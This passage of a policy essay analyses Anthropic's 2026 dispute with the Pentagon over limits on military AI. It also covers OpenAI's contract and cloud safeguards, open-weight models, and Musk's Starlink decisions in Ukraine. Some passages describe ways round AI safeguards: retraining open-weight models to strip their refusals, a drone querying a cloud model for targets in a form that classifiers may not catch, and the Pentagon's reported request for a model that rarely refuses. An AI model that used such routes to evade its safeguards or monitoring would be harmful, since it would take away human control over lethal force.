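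The ruling allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier but does not require it to. A future Secretary could accept a limit on autonomous weapons, and even the current Pentagon was still exchanging contract drafts with Anthropic the day after it designated the company. The threat to other suppliers therefore depends heavily on who runs the Pentagon.

### What neither court decided

Neither court ruled on whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. Lin noted Anthropic's view that it is not, but she could find retaliation without deciding whether that view was correct. The D.C. Circuit did not need to decide this either, because it read the statute as covering restrictions whether or not they are well founded.

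The courts also did not decide whether the Defense Production Act could force a developer to supply a model without its restrictions. Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic instead of invoking the Act, so the company had no order under it to challenge. He or a successor could still threaten to use the Act, and developers cannot know how a court would rule.

Neither court recognised a right for Anthropic to sell to the Pentagon on its own terms. Judge Lin protected the company's freedom to explain its limits, but she left the government free to buy from others. No judge had to decide whether a developer should restrict lawful uses of its model, or whether the Pentagon is wise to buy only from companies that do not.

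## OpenAI and other suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms

On 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth announced that he would blacklist Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Earlier that day its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he shared Anthropic's "red lines" on military use, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Critics of company limits often argue that refusing is pointless because a competitor will sell the same thing, as OpenAI did here despite professing the same principles.

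### OpenAI's red lines and its contract

OpenAI published extracts from the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and listed three uses it would not allow: mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

The contract is looser than the list. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", except to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Any use in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems must also pass rigorous testing under the Pentagon's directive, which the contract cites by date (25 January 2023).

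The condition about human control in OpenAI's clause may rarely apply. No American statute requires a person to control autonomous weapons in general, and the directive asks only for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and allows weapons that pass its reviews. This contradicts Michael's statement to CBS News, reported by Michigan Public, that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred the use of AI for autonomous weapons. If he were right, OpenAI's clause would be strong.

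On 2 March OpenAI announced extra wording for its Pentagon agreement, all about surveillance. The Pentagon must not intentionally use the system to monitor Americans, including by tracking them with personal data bought commercially. Its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use it. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* attributes the hasty change to a backlash from the public and OpenAI's staff.

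The ban on tracking people through purchased data probably goes beyond the law, because the government may buy such records without a warrant. Lawyers could still dispute this, since the wording begins "consistent with applicable laws" and covers only deliberate surveillance. OpenAI announced the concession on the date of the memorandum in which Michael complained that Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law. OpenAI announced no similar change to the weapons clause.

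### Technical control in place of a veto

OpenAI argues that it can enforce its limits better than Anthropic could, because it controls how it delivers the model. The Pentagon can use the model only through the cloud, and OpenAI does not install it on machines in the field, such as drones. OpenAI runs the safeguards around the model and can update the classifiers that flag forbidden requests. It says it will not supply a version without safety training. Engineers with security clearances help the Pentagon use the system, and cleared safety researchers work with them.

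If this account is accurate, OpenAI can see far more than Anthropic, which cannot read the military's prompts on classified networks. Tillipman (2026), a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, thinks OpenAI's control of the cloud and the safety systems may constrain the Pentagon more than the clauses Anthropic wanted would have.

But delivering the model through the cloud does not rule out autonomous weapons as firmly as OpenAI claims. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, and says it is confident that the Pentagon cannot use its models for such weapons. The argument is good when a drone has lost its radio link. But a drone with a working link could send pictures to a model in the cloud and receive a target in reply, without anyone approving it. The delay would probably be too long against an incoming missile, but not against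 a parked truck. OpenAI's classifiers would have to detect this use, and a request to identify a truck looks much the same whether an analyst or a drone sends it.

OpenAI's cleared engineers are there to help the Pentagon as well as to monitor it. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told Biddle that under the 2025 contracts with four AI companies, engineers work "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on surveillance and targeting. Such engineers are more likely to notice a breach than a supplier with no access, but OpenAI does not say they can halt an operation. The company says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

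The Pentagon has also sought a model that rarely refuses requests, though it is unclear whether the signed contract included this. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon requested a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation while the Pentagon investigated.

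OpenAI's safeguards may also be more legally vulnerable than Anthropic's were. OpenAI runs and updates its filter, which gives it the kind of power to block use that Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to prevent. The filter also fits the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" at least as well as Anthropic's usage policy did. OpenAI can therefore keep these safeguards only as long as the Pentagon tolerates them.

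### Limits that refer to existing law

Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) concludes that the published extract gives OpenAI no free-standing right to forbid a lawful use. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *All Lawful Use* adds that the Pentagon can change many of the relevant rules whenever it likes. On this view, OpenAI's clause forbids a use only while the Pentagon's own rules forbid it.

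OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they existed at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. Its national security lead said the company intended this. Astral Codex Ten replies that contract law does not usually work that way.

The wording only partly supports OpenAI. A court could well read the dated reference to the directive as meaning only that version, but the date appears only in the sentence on testing. The sentence on human control has no date and refers to what law, regulation or policy "requires". Adding "as in force on the date of signature" could have settled this.

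Repeating the law in a contract can still be useful. According to Washington Technology, it may not change the government's obligations, but it can change what happens if the government fails to meet them. A company generally cannot sue because officials violated other people's constitutional rights, but it can act when a customer breaks its contract with the company. It would need to find out about the breach and be willing to lose the business. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, considers secret agreements and technical assurances no substitute for enforceable legal limits.

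### xAI and the eight suppliers announced in May

xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard before OpenAI's deal. On 23 February a defence official confirmed that the company would let the military use Grok on classified systems for all lawful purposes, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Unlike OpenAI, xAI did not present the deal as protecting red lines of its own.

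In its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* of 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. All eight agreed to "lawful operational use". Several mainly supply chips or cloud computing, and Reflection, a start-up, had not publicly released a model as of July.

The Pentagon did not publish the contracts. OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company, including Anthropic, the same terms. In her July letter, Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight contracts were the same and whether any company had received narrower language that Anthropic was never offered. The answers would show whether the Pentagon objects to any limits set by developers or only to Anthropic's. According to Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026),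 an OpenAI official told staff that talks with Anthropic had failed because Amodei had offended the Pentagon's leaders, partly with his blog posts.

### The jammed drone under three contracts

Suppose the drone in the earlier example runs a small version of a developer's model. It loses its radio link on the way to one truck and picks out another. Whether the contract permits this depends on the type of contract and on whether Hegseth's rewrite of the directive drops the senior review.

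| Contract | Under the 2023 directive | After a rewrite without the senior review |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" | The drone may attack if the strike is lawful. Pentagon policy also requires testing and senior approval, but the supplier has no right to insist on them. | The drone may attack if the strike is lawful, and nobody senior has to approve the weapon. |
| Limit tied to current law and policy | The drone may attack if the weapon has passed testing and both senior reviews, or if officials have waived the reviews. | If the contract fixes the 2023 text, nothing changes. If it follows later policy, the senior review disappears. |
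| Limit beyond the law: a person approves each target | The drone may continue to the first truck but may not attack the second. | The same limit applies. |

When a contract is signed, "any lawful use" and the limit tied to policy allow almost the same uses, because the Pentagon is already following its own rules. They differ only when the rules change. A policy-based limit therefore serves mostly to protect the supplier against later changes, and its wording determines whether it does.

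OpenAI's published wording falls between the two readings of the policy-based limit. It arguably locks in the 2023 testing standard, but it does not mention the senior review.

In practice, OpenAI's clause would not decide this case, because the company does not put its models on drones. No statute forbids it from doing so. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but kept a limit that the law does not require, and the Pentagon signed the contract. This could be a useful model for other developers, since a company can easily check whether it has installed its software on a drone. The limit would end if a later contract covered edge devices such as drones.

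### What replaced Claude, and how long it took

Before the dispute, Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's most sensitive systems. In mid-February an official conceded that the military would find Claude hard to replace quickly because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government applications, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

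American forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran after Trump's ban, two sources told CBS News (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*). In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off Anthropic (Bloomberg, in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). By 10 September about 90% of the classified work had moved, and the Maven targeting system had switched months earlier, Michael told reporters (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had aimed to stop using Anthropic's products by the end of August but did so in early October, according to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean news report based on BBC reporting.

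Replacing Claude took about seven months. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model takes little time. But the Pentagon also had to rebuild the connections to other software, get security approvals and retrain its staff. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

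It is less clear whether the military ended up with worse models. In February officials considered Grok less advanced and less reliable than Claude, according to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model, and found Grok much faster than both. He had led the fight against Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge, and he was comparing new models with one that the Pentagon was removing. But models improve quickly, so OpenAI had plausibly caught up.

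An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems. This is weak evidence about the models, because the official attributed the difference to features missing from the government's portal, such as AI agents and access to email.

### What one refusal achieves

The seven-month delay happened because the Pentagon excluded Anthropic altogether, and it affected intelligence and planning work that the company was willing to go on supporting. Kahn explained that Claude summarised information for the Pentagon and had no connection to weapons. The delay therefore does not measure what Anthropic's weapons limit achieved, and nothing on the public record suggests that Anthropic's refusal delayed any autonomous weapon.

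Anthropic's refusal probably influenced competitors' terms. More than 875 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, according to Malwarebytes' *Pentagon ditches Anthropic AI over security risk and OpenAI takes over* (2026), and OpenAI tightened its surveillance wording within days. Without the public refusal, few people would have read OpenAI's contract so closely. But this pressure did not change the weapons clause or stop Google from signing in April.

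Anthropic's refusal also left other suppliers with less leverage to refuse. Michael now says relying on a single model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, and the Pentagon has several suppliers on its classified networks. If OpenAI objected to a use, officials could switch to a competitor much faster than they replaced Claude.

Defenders of company limits face a dilemma. A refusal has the most effect when nobody else can supply the product, but that is also when a private company comes closest to holding a veto over the government. This is the strongest objection to Hospira's decision on execution drugs. When there are many suppliers, a refusal is easy to justify as an ordinary business choice but achieves little.

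A company may have a reason to refuse even if it expects its refusal to change nothing. If someone believes that a weapon will kill civilians by mistake, a colleague's willingness to build it doesn't make it acceptable for them to do so. This justifies a company in staying out of the work, but not in claiming that its refusal protects civilians.

### The argument about rival states

OpenAI justifies its deal partly by pointing to adversaries that are building AI into their own forces. If American developers refuse to supply autonomous weapons while Chinese or Russian developers supply them, American soldiers could face faster weapons than their own. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly already select its own targets.

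The argument that Anthropic's refusal weakens the United States is hard to reconcile with the claim that refusals are pointless. The refusal can weaken the country only if OpenAI and xAI cannot fully replace Claude, and in that case it has real effects. Critics can make both arguments only by claiming that the substitute arrives late or performs a little worse, but then the harm to national defence is as limited as the refusal's effect.

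The argument is also weaker for language models than for autonomous weapons in general, because defence companies such as Anduril can supply the small programs that drones mostly use when jammed. A rival's willingness to use an unreliable weapon is also a weak reason to copy it, since a drone that attacks the wrong trucks wastes ammunition and may hit its own side.

The case against company limits on autonomous weapons is strongest where speed decides the outcome. A developer can exempt supervised missile defences from its limits, but if the enemy sends thousands of autonomous drones and the best defence is a similar swarm, even a sensible limit would weaken the defence.

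Governments could reduce that disadvantage by agreeing to the same limits, although they would struggle to verify each other's software. In October, the United States and Russia voted against negotiating such rules. The Pentagon can fairly say that it must prepare for rivals without limits, but the US government's opposition to negotiations helps keep those rivals unrestricted.

### Models that anyone can download

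An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download it, run it on their own computers and keep it indefinitely. The developer cannot monitor its use, update its filters or withdraw it. Engineers can also retrain it, which often removes its refusals.

The developer of an open-weight model can ban weapons use in its licence, but it has little chance of enforcing the ban. It would have to discover the breach and then sue. A foreign army is unlikely to appear in an American court, and by then it would already have the model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an open-weight Llama model, made by the American company Meta, for military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could do little more than call the use unauthorised.

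Open-weight models are a particular problem for a limit like OpenAI's, because an army that cannot put a cloud model on a drone can download an open-weight model and compress it until it fits. DW describes Reflection, one of the Pentagon's eight suppliers, as a maker of open-source AI, so the Pentagon may soon have an American option. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish capable open-weight models, which American developers' policies don't cover.

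Refusals still matter where the newest closed models are much better than those an army can download, or where the army lacks the engineers to adapt a downloaded one. Both gaps shrink with time. A developer that opposes autonomous weapons but publishes its weights has in effect given up its limit, whatever the terms of its licence.

### A joint limit and the antitrust problem

If companies decide separately whether to refuse the Pentagon's terms, at least one is likely to accept. Suppose eight companies could supply a model for autonomous weapons, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing. The chance that all eight refuse is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%, so the Pentagon would have about a 57% chance of finding a willing supplier. A joint commitment to refuse would prevent this as long as no company broke it.

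The employees who signed the open letter similarly wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each one fear that the others would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". OpenAI says several other frontier developers generally share its red lines, so disagreement over the principle was not the main obstacle.

The Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious when competitors jointly refuse to deal with a buyer. A developer may refuse on its own and explain why in public, but it takes a much greater legal risk if it contacts its rivals and asks them to refuse too.

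Good motives are not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly stopped representing poor defendants until the city raised their fees. Developers could argue that their case is different from the lawyers' because a limit on weapons would cost them money. Courts also accept many industry safety standards after weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, but a standard that left the Pentagon with no supplier would be among the hardest to defend.

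Companies have safer ways to act together. Antitrust law protects joint lobbying of Congress, and a statute would bind every supplier equally. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. OpenAI says the Pentagon plans a working group with frontier developers and cloud providers, where they could discuss common terms openly.

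All of these routes need the government's consent, so they are unlikely to produce a limit that the Pentagon strongly opposes. They could still produce one it would accept, such as a shared testing standard or a rule against putting general-purpose models on weapons that target people. A joint refusal that succeeded without that consent would be the hardest kind to justify democratically, because the companies together would have decided what an elected government could buy.

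## Starlink in Ukraine and the objection that companies should not make foreign policy

A company can restrict what governments do, without any agreement among rivals, if nobody else sells a comparable product. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has been in that position in Ukraine since 2022. Its Starlink service connects dish terminals to satellites in low orbit, giving Ukrainian forces internet access where the war has destroyed ordinary networks. Starlink is a communications service, not an AI model, but Musk's decisions about where it works are a clear example of private choices affecting another country's war.

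Two days after Russia's invasion in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink. Musk answered within ten hours that the service was active. By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals, about half of them from Poland, according to Reuters (2025). Soldiers use them to send drone video to commanders and to correct artillery fire. *Starlink is utterly essential in Ukraine* (Horton and Korolchuk) quotes a soldier who expected more deaths and injuries without Starlink. An officer interviewed for the piece thought the army would survive losing it but fight much less effectively.

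### The refusal to extend coverage to Crimea

In September 2022 Ukraine tried to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive sea drones. Starlink did not work there, and the attack failed. A year later Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had secretly told his engineers that night to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Snopes (2023) reports that CNN and The Washington Post repeated the claim and later corrected it.

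Musk replied that he had not turned Starlink off, because it had never been active around Crimea. He said that Ukrainian officials had made an emergency request to activate it as far as Sevastopol, and that he had refused. In a post quoted by Fortune (2023), Isaacson said he had mistakenly thought that Musk first decided the policy on the night of the attack.

The corrected accounts still differ slightly. The Washington Post's correction, which appears in The Daily Wire's *Author Corrects Reporting On Elon Musk Cutting Ukraine's Access To Starlink*, says Musk "had already disabled" coverage near the coast, whereas Musk says there was no coverage there to disable. Nobody disputes that the Ukrainians believed they had coverage, found during the operation that they did not, and asked Musk for it without success.

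Musk has given two reasons. He told Isaacson that Ukraine obviously meant to sink most of the Russian fleet, and that helping would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. A few days after his denial, he said that American sanctions had prevented SpaceX from activating Starlink in Crimea without government approval. Snopes asked the Treasury Department to confirm this but had no answer when it published.

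Both reasons could be true. Sanctions may explain why the service was off, while fear of escalation explains why Musk did not want to turn it on. He also said that he would have obeyed a presidential order to activate it, but that none came.

### The reported shutdown near Kherson

In July 2025, Reuters described a more serious intervention. Three people familiar with the order said Musk told a senior engineer around 30 September 2022 to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said the outage was why troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav. Ukraine later recaptured both Beryslav and the city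 of Kherson.

SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify an error. Four months earlier, Musk had written about switching off Starlink in Ukraine, "We would never do such a thing."

The evidence for the outage is stronger than the evidence for its cause. Two named witnesses, a military signals specialist and a drone expert, described losing the connection, although one remembered it lasting several hours and the other several days. The claim that Musk ordered it rests on the three unnamed people. Reuters could not establish his reason or the exact timing. The three believed he feared nuclear retaliation, a fear that some senior American officials shared. Musk had been talking to the Biden administration for weeks and had asked officials where and how Ukraine was using Starlink.

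If Reuters is right, Musk withdrew a service that soldiers were relying on during an advance, whereas he had only declined to extend it to Crimea.

### How the Pentagon took over part of the service

When Musk refused the Crimea request, SpaceX was donating the service and had no military contract for it. The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it was buying Starlink for Ukraine, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Buying Musk's Starlink for Ukraine* (2023). The Gaze's *Pentagon to Provide Ukraine with "Uncuttable" Starlink Terminals* cites a New York Times report that the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and gave the Pentagon control over their signal settings.

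Musk may have welcomed this. Isaacson said Musk handed over control of some terminals to distance himself from responsibility for the war, according to Militarnyi's *SpaceX relinquishes control of 'Ukrainian' Starlink terminals to Pentagon*. In December 2024 a second contract connected 2,500 more terminals to Starshield, the encrypted military version, bringing the total to 3,000, according to Pentagon figures quoted in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine's Access to Starshield* (2024). Those 3,000 were about 6% of the terminals Ukraine had received by April 2025.

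The contracts moved some decisions from SpaceX to Washington, and none of them to Kyiv.

The Crimea story also changed how American officials thought about their own suppliers. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary under President Joe Biden, said in September 2023 that the armed forces could not rely on commercial systems in wartime without "some assurances that they're going to be available". Copp (2023) reports in *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?* that military planners were considering what future contracts should say about use in combat. The worry behind Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause is older than the Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic. But Kendall asked for assurance that a service would be available, and a supplier can give that while stating in advance what the service is not for.

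### Strikes inside Russia and the speed cap of October 2026

SpaceX forbids the use of its commercial Starlink service in weapons, but it also sells a separate product, Starshield, which the Pentagon buys for purposes that include guiding attack drones. In March 2026, after a user posted a picture of an American attack drone that seemed to carry a Starlink terminal, Musk wrote that using commercial terminals in weapons broke the terms of service and that SpaceX shuts down such use when it finds it. The Pentagon denied any breach.

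*Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* (Jeans, 2026) reports that SpaceX then argued that the Pentagon should pay about $25,000 per terminal for these drones instead of $5,000. The Pentagon agreed, which almost doubled the cost of each drone. Musk called the report false. If the report is accurate, the rule against weapons also separates a cheap product from an expensive one, so it is hard to read the rule as purely moral.

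Musk let Ukraine use Starlink on its own territory, including the parts Russia occupies, but not inside Russia. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky asked Trump to help persuade Musk to lift that restriction (Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley, *Moscow views SpaceX's Starlink as a grave threat*, 2026). He proposed allowing its use up to 200 kilometres inside Russia, enough to reach ballistic missile launchers, according to The Irish Times (*Ukraine seeks Musk's go-ahead to use Starlink-equipped drones inside Russia*, 2026). Trump made no commitment. Three sources told the Kyiv Independent that Musk remained opposed, despite reports to the contrary (*Musk opposes allowing Ukraine to use Starlink for strikes on Russia*, 2026).

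In October the military version, Starshield, also failed. Its connections were dropping at speeds above 160 kilometres an hour, which made Ukraine's interceptor drones less effective against jet-powered Russian attack drones. News of the problem emerged on 14 October. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*, reports that Ukrainian officials complained they had received no warning.

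Nobody has publicly accepted responsibility for the cap. Trump said the decision was not his, and The Telegraph attributed it to Musk personally. Musk wrote that the American government controls Starshield. Yet on 23 October Trump said that Musk had lifted the restrictions, which implies that Musk had the power to do so. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cannot use Starlink for long-range strikes on Russia* (2026) sets out these claims and reports that the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal opened an investigation. Senators from both parties threatened to block Trump's nominees. Full service returned on 24 October.

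Musk's justification was that Ukraine had used the commercial service for offensive drone strikes, a "loophole" that SpaceX had just closed. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, answered that commercial terminals had been limited to between 70 and 90 kilometres an hour since the winter and did not work in Russia, so deep strikes were physically impossible. His answer does not cover slower weapons near the front, and Ukrainian drone specialists had already told Reuters that some sea and bomber drones carried Starlink antennas. Musk was probably right that Ukraine used Starlink in attacks. But that use was publicly known long before October 2026, and it does not explain why the military version slowed down.

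Starlink's published terms exclude "offensive or defensive weaponry", but Musk said that the commercial service was for "civilian or defensive use". The terms therefore forbid an interceptor drone that destroys incoming missiles, while Musk's description allows it. The difference mattered because, as Gatopoulos (2026) reports in *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms*, the cap disrupted air defences during daily Russian attacks.

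### The case that only elected leaders should control force

Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, asked about the Anthropic dispute, "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" He argues that even an obvious rule against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. A supplier that can act on its own answers to those questions shares in decisions about war. Luckey sells weapons to the Pentagon and competes for its money with companies like Anthropic, but his argument does not depend on that.

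The America First Policy Institute made a similar case in its brief supporting the government. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) says that a company cannot sell itself as indispensable to American power and then decide when the country may use its technology in its own defence, and that operational control can't rest with "a private permission structure". Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, compared AI companies with other military suppliers in The Washington Times (2026). He wrote that Ford built thousands of bombers in the Second World War without asking to see the target lists, and that nobody expects the mechanic who tunes a fighter jet to approve its flight path.

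Gantt (2026), a Harvard law student, makes the most careful version of the objection in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, an essay for Tech Policy Press. Gantt agrees with Anthropic's restrictions and condemns the Pentagon's punishment of the company, but calls the practice "reverse regulation" because private firms set terms for public institutions. Anthropic's leaders hold no office, voters cannot remove them, and nothing ensures that their views match the public's.

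Gantt's most original argument is that private limits weaken public debate. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, the restrictions would have taken effect without a protest, a hearing or a vote, and voters would have learned less about how the administration wanted to use AI. Gantt argues that people who feel protected stop pressing for a law. The exposure of illegal domestic spying in the 1970s led Congress to pass a surveillance statute in 1978, and he thinks durable protection needs that kind of public anger. He also sees Anthropic's good intentions as a problem, because a company that claims to act for everyone takes over more of the work of elected representatives than a lobbyist who openly seeks a private advantage.

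The strongest form of the objection applies even when an executive decides well. Musk may have helped to prevent a nuclear crisis, and Amodei may be right about Claude. But armed force is the gravest power a state has, and it is tolerable in a democracy because the public can dismiss the people who use it. Voters can remove a president who fights a bad war, but they have no such power over Musk, Amodei or a less thoughtful executive who later holds the same position.

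### Rules that one country's companies set for everyone

Outside the United States the complaint is broader, because people there elect neither the executives nor the officials who regulate them. Abiri (2026), a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that no democratic body has the authority to choose the principles that AI models follow. A team in San Francisco decided the values of Claude, which people use in dozens of countries.

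Abiri points out that Anthropic has shown that it can consult the public. In 2023 it invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a model, and only about half of the resulting principles overlapped with the company's own list. Abiri complains that the company's 2026 constitution for Claude does not mention the experiment. Even if Anthropic had adopted the results, they would have represented only Americans.

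Yashweer Singh, an Indian policy researcher, argues in The Wire (2026) that a company that trains its model to refuse autonomous targeting is making a judgment about permissible force, which states have traditionally made by negotiating treaties. He finds it alarming that corporate safety teams make such choices without a democratic mandate or a treaty.

The two restrictions Anthropic defended support part of this complaint. One protects only *Americans* from mass surveillance, and the company's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis. Amodei could reply that the American constitution also protects Americans more than foreigners, but that would only restate the objection. The terms for ordinary customers were stricter than the Pentagon's, so a Ukrainian drone unit using the public version of Claude would have had less freedom than the American armed forces, even though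 the unit was defending its country from invasion.

Some governments are wary of depending on Starlink. Taiwanese officials worry about Musk's business interests in China, where Tesla has a major factory, and Taiwan is developing its own satellite network. In Italy, a person familiar with President Sergio Mattarella's views told Reuters that the country needed "more than Musk's word" that nobody could shut it out. Poland uses several satellite systems at once, despite the cost.

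But the complaint from abroad does not support the Pentagon's position. If Anthropic had agreed to "any lawful use", the American government would have made the decisions instead, and Iranians and Venezuelans cannot vote for that government either. For people outside the United States, a company's limit may be one of the few checks on what American forces do with its product. Abiri and Singh want public rules, set by legislatures and treaties, but the United States voted in October against negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons.

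### Declining to sell is different from commanding

The podcast host Rob Wiblin has called for government oversight of AI for years, and critics accused people like him of hypocrisy for siding with Anthropic. Wiblin (2026) replies to Luckey that believing in democracy means accepting that elected leaders should control the armed forces, but not that every citizen must help with whatever those leaders want. China and North Korea can demand such help from their citizens, and he argues that the freedom to refuse is part of what makes a country democratic.

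This is right about refusal, although Wiblin overstates it slightly. Democracies do compel people to pay taxes, serve on juries and sometimes fight, but they do it through statutes that a legislature has debated and courts can review, which is different from a deadline set by a cabinet secretary. Elected governments also have to respect rights that no majority can vote away in an ordinary election. The California ruling against the Pentagon protected one of those rights, Anthropic's freedom of speech.

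Even the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may refuse to sell, and objects only to selling with conditions. But a company that sets conditions is refusing to sell for some uses. A caterer who will cook for an army base but not for a prison camp has not taken command of the army, which can hire another caterer. Conditions begin to resemble command only when the buyer has no other supplier or learns of them too late to change its plans.

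Wiblin accepts that the Pentagon may have had good reason to end the contract, but adds that a sensible defence secretary might welcome the restrictions as protection against a less scrupulous successor.

He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to back AI companies that restrict military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll is a good answer to anyone who thinks Anthropic defied the public, but a weaker one to Gantt, whose concern is who has the right to decide. Poll results change with events and question wording, and a company that agreed with the public in this poll could ignore the next one.

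### Whom "any lawful use" puts in charge

Congress has not passed a statute on whether a machine may choose whom to kill, and officials can rewrite the Pentagon's own rules. The "any lawful use" clause therefore transfers that choice from Amodei to Hegseth and gives Congress no additional say, although the wording implies that Congress decides.

The America First Policy Institute, which defended Hegseth in court, comes close to conceding this. Its paper *In Claude We Trust?* argues that worries about lawful mass surveillance belong in Congress, not in a contract dispute. Yet the Pentagon had also insisted on settling the matter by contract, on terms that allowed every lawful form of surveillance. If Congress should decide, neither side's contract language should settle the question in the meantime.

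Defenders of the Pentagon can answer that the president is also elected, and that Congress could ban autonomous weapons but has chosen not to. This gives the executive a much better claim than a company to decide how American forces fight, but it does not entitle the executive to a particular company's product. Anthropic's restrictions also left Congress free to authorise autonomous weapons, forbid them or pay another developer to build them.

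There is some evidence for Gantt's fear that private limits make legislators complacent. Congress did little about autonomous weapons while few people knew of the restrictions on Claude, and a Senate committee wrote its rules on human supervision four months after Anthropic's public refusal. The timing does not prove a connection, since senators had other reasons to act. But if publicity does lead to legislation, the publicity in this case came from Anthropic's refusal. Gantt's fear is justified for restrictions that nobody hears about, and a company can avoid that problem by publishing its terms.

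### Limits announced in advance and vetoes during an operation

The democratic objection applies to some company decisions much more than to others. The table compares Starlink with the AI cases on whether the customer could plan around the limit, whether it could use another supplier, and whether outsiders could examine the reason for the limit.

| Case | Did the customer know the limit beforehand? | Could it replace the supplier? | Was the reason public? |
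|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink off Crimea, 2022 | No | No | Only a year later |
| Starlink near Kherson, 2022 (SpaceX disputes the report) | No | No | No |
| Starshield speed cap, 2026 | No, according to Ukrainian officials | No | Disputed, as is who decided |
| Google's weapons pledge, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's two restrictions | Yes | Yes, in about seven months | Yes |
| OpenAI's contract, 2026 | Yes, but its filters work during use | Yes | Yes |

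If a company sets a general limit in advance, commanders know what they cannot count on and can train, buy and plan accordingly. A veto during an operation gives an executive power over a particular battle after soldiers have committed themselves. The executive must also judge that battle, usually with access to less intelligence than the government has.

If Reuters is right, the Kherson shutdown was plainly a veto. Crimea is harder to classify. SpaceX may have set the boundary long before the attack, which would make it a general limit, but Isaacson says Musk kept it secret. For the crews steering the drones, a secret limit had the same effect as a sudden veto. SpaceX could have avoided most of the criticism by giving Ukraine a map of the coverage.

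Anthropic's restrictions were in the usage policy from the start, and Wiblin notes that its contract did not allow it to cut the military off suddenly. The disputed conversation about missile attacks makes the difference between a general limit and a veto less clear, because a limit is partly a veto if its exceptions depend on a telephone call. The question that an Anthropic executive reportedly asked about the Venezuela raid raises the same problem.

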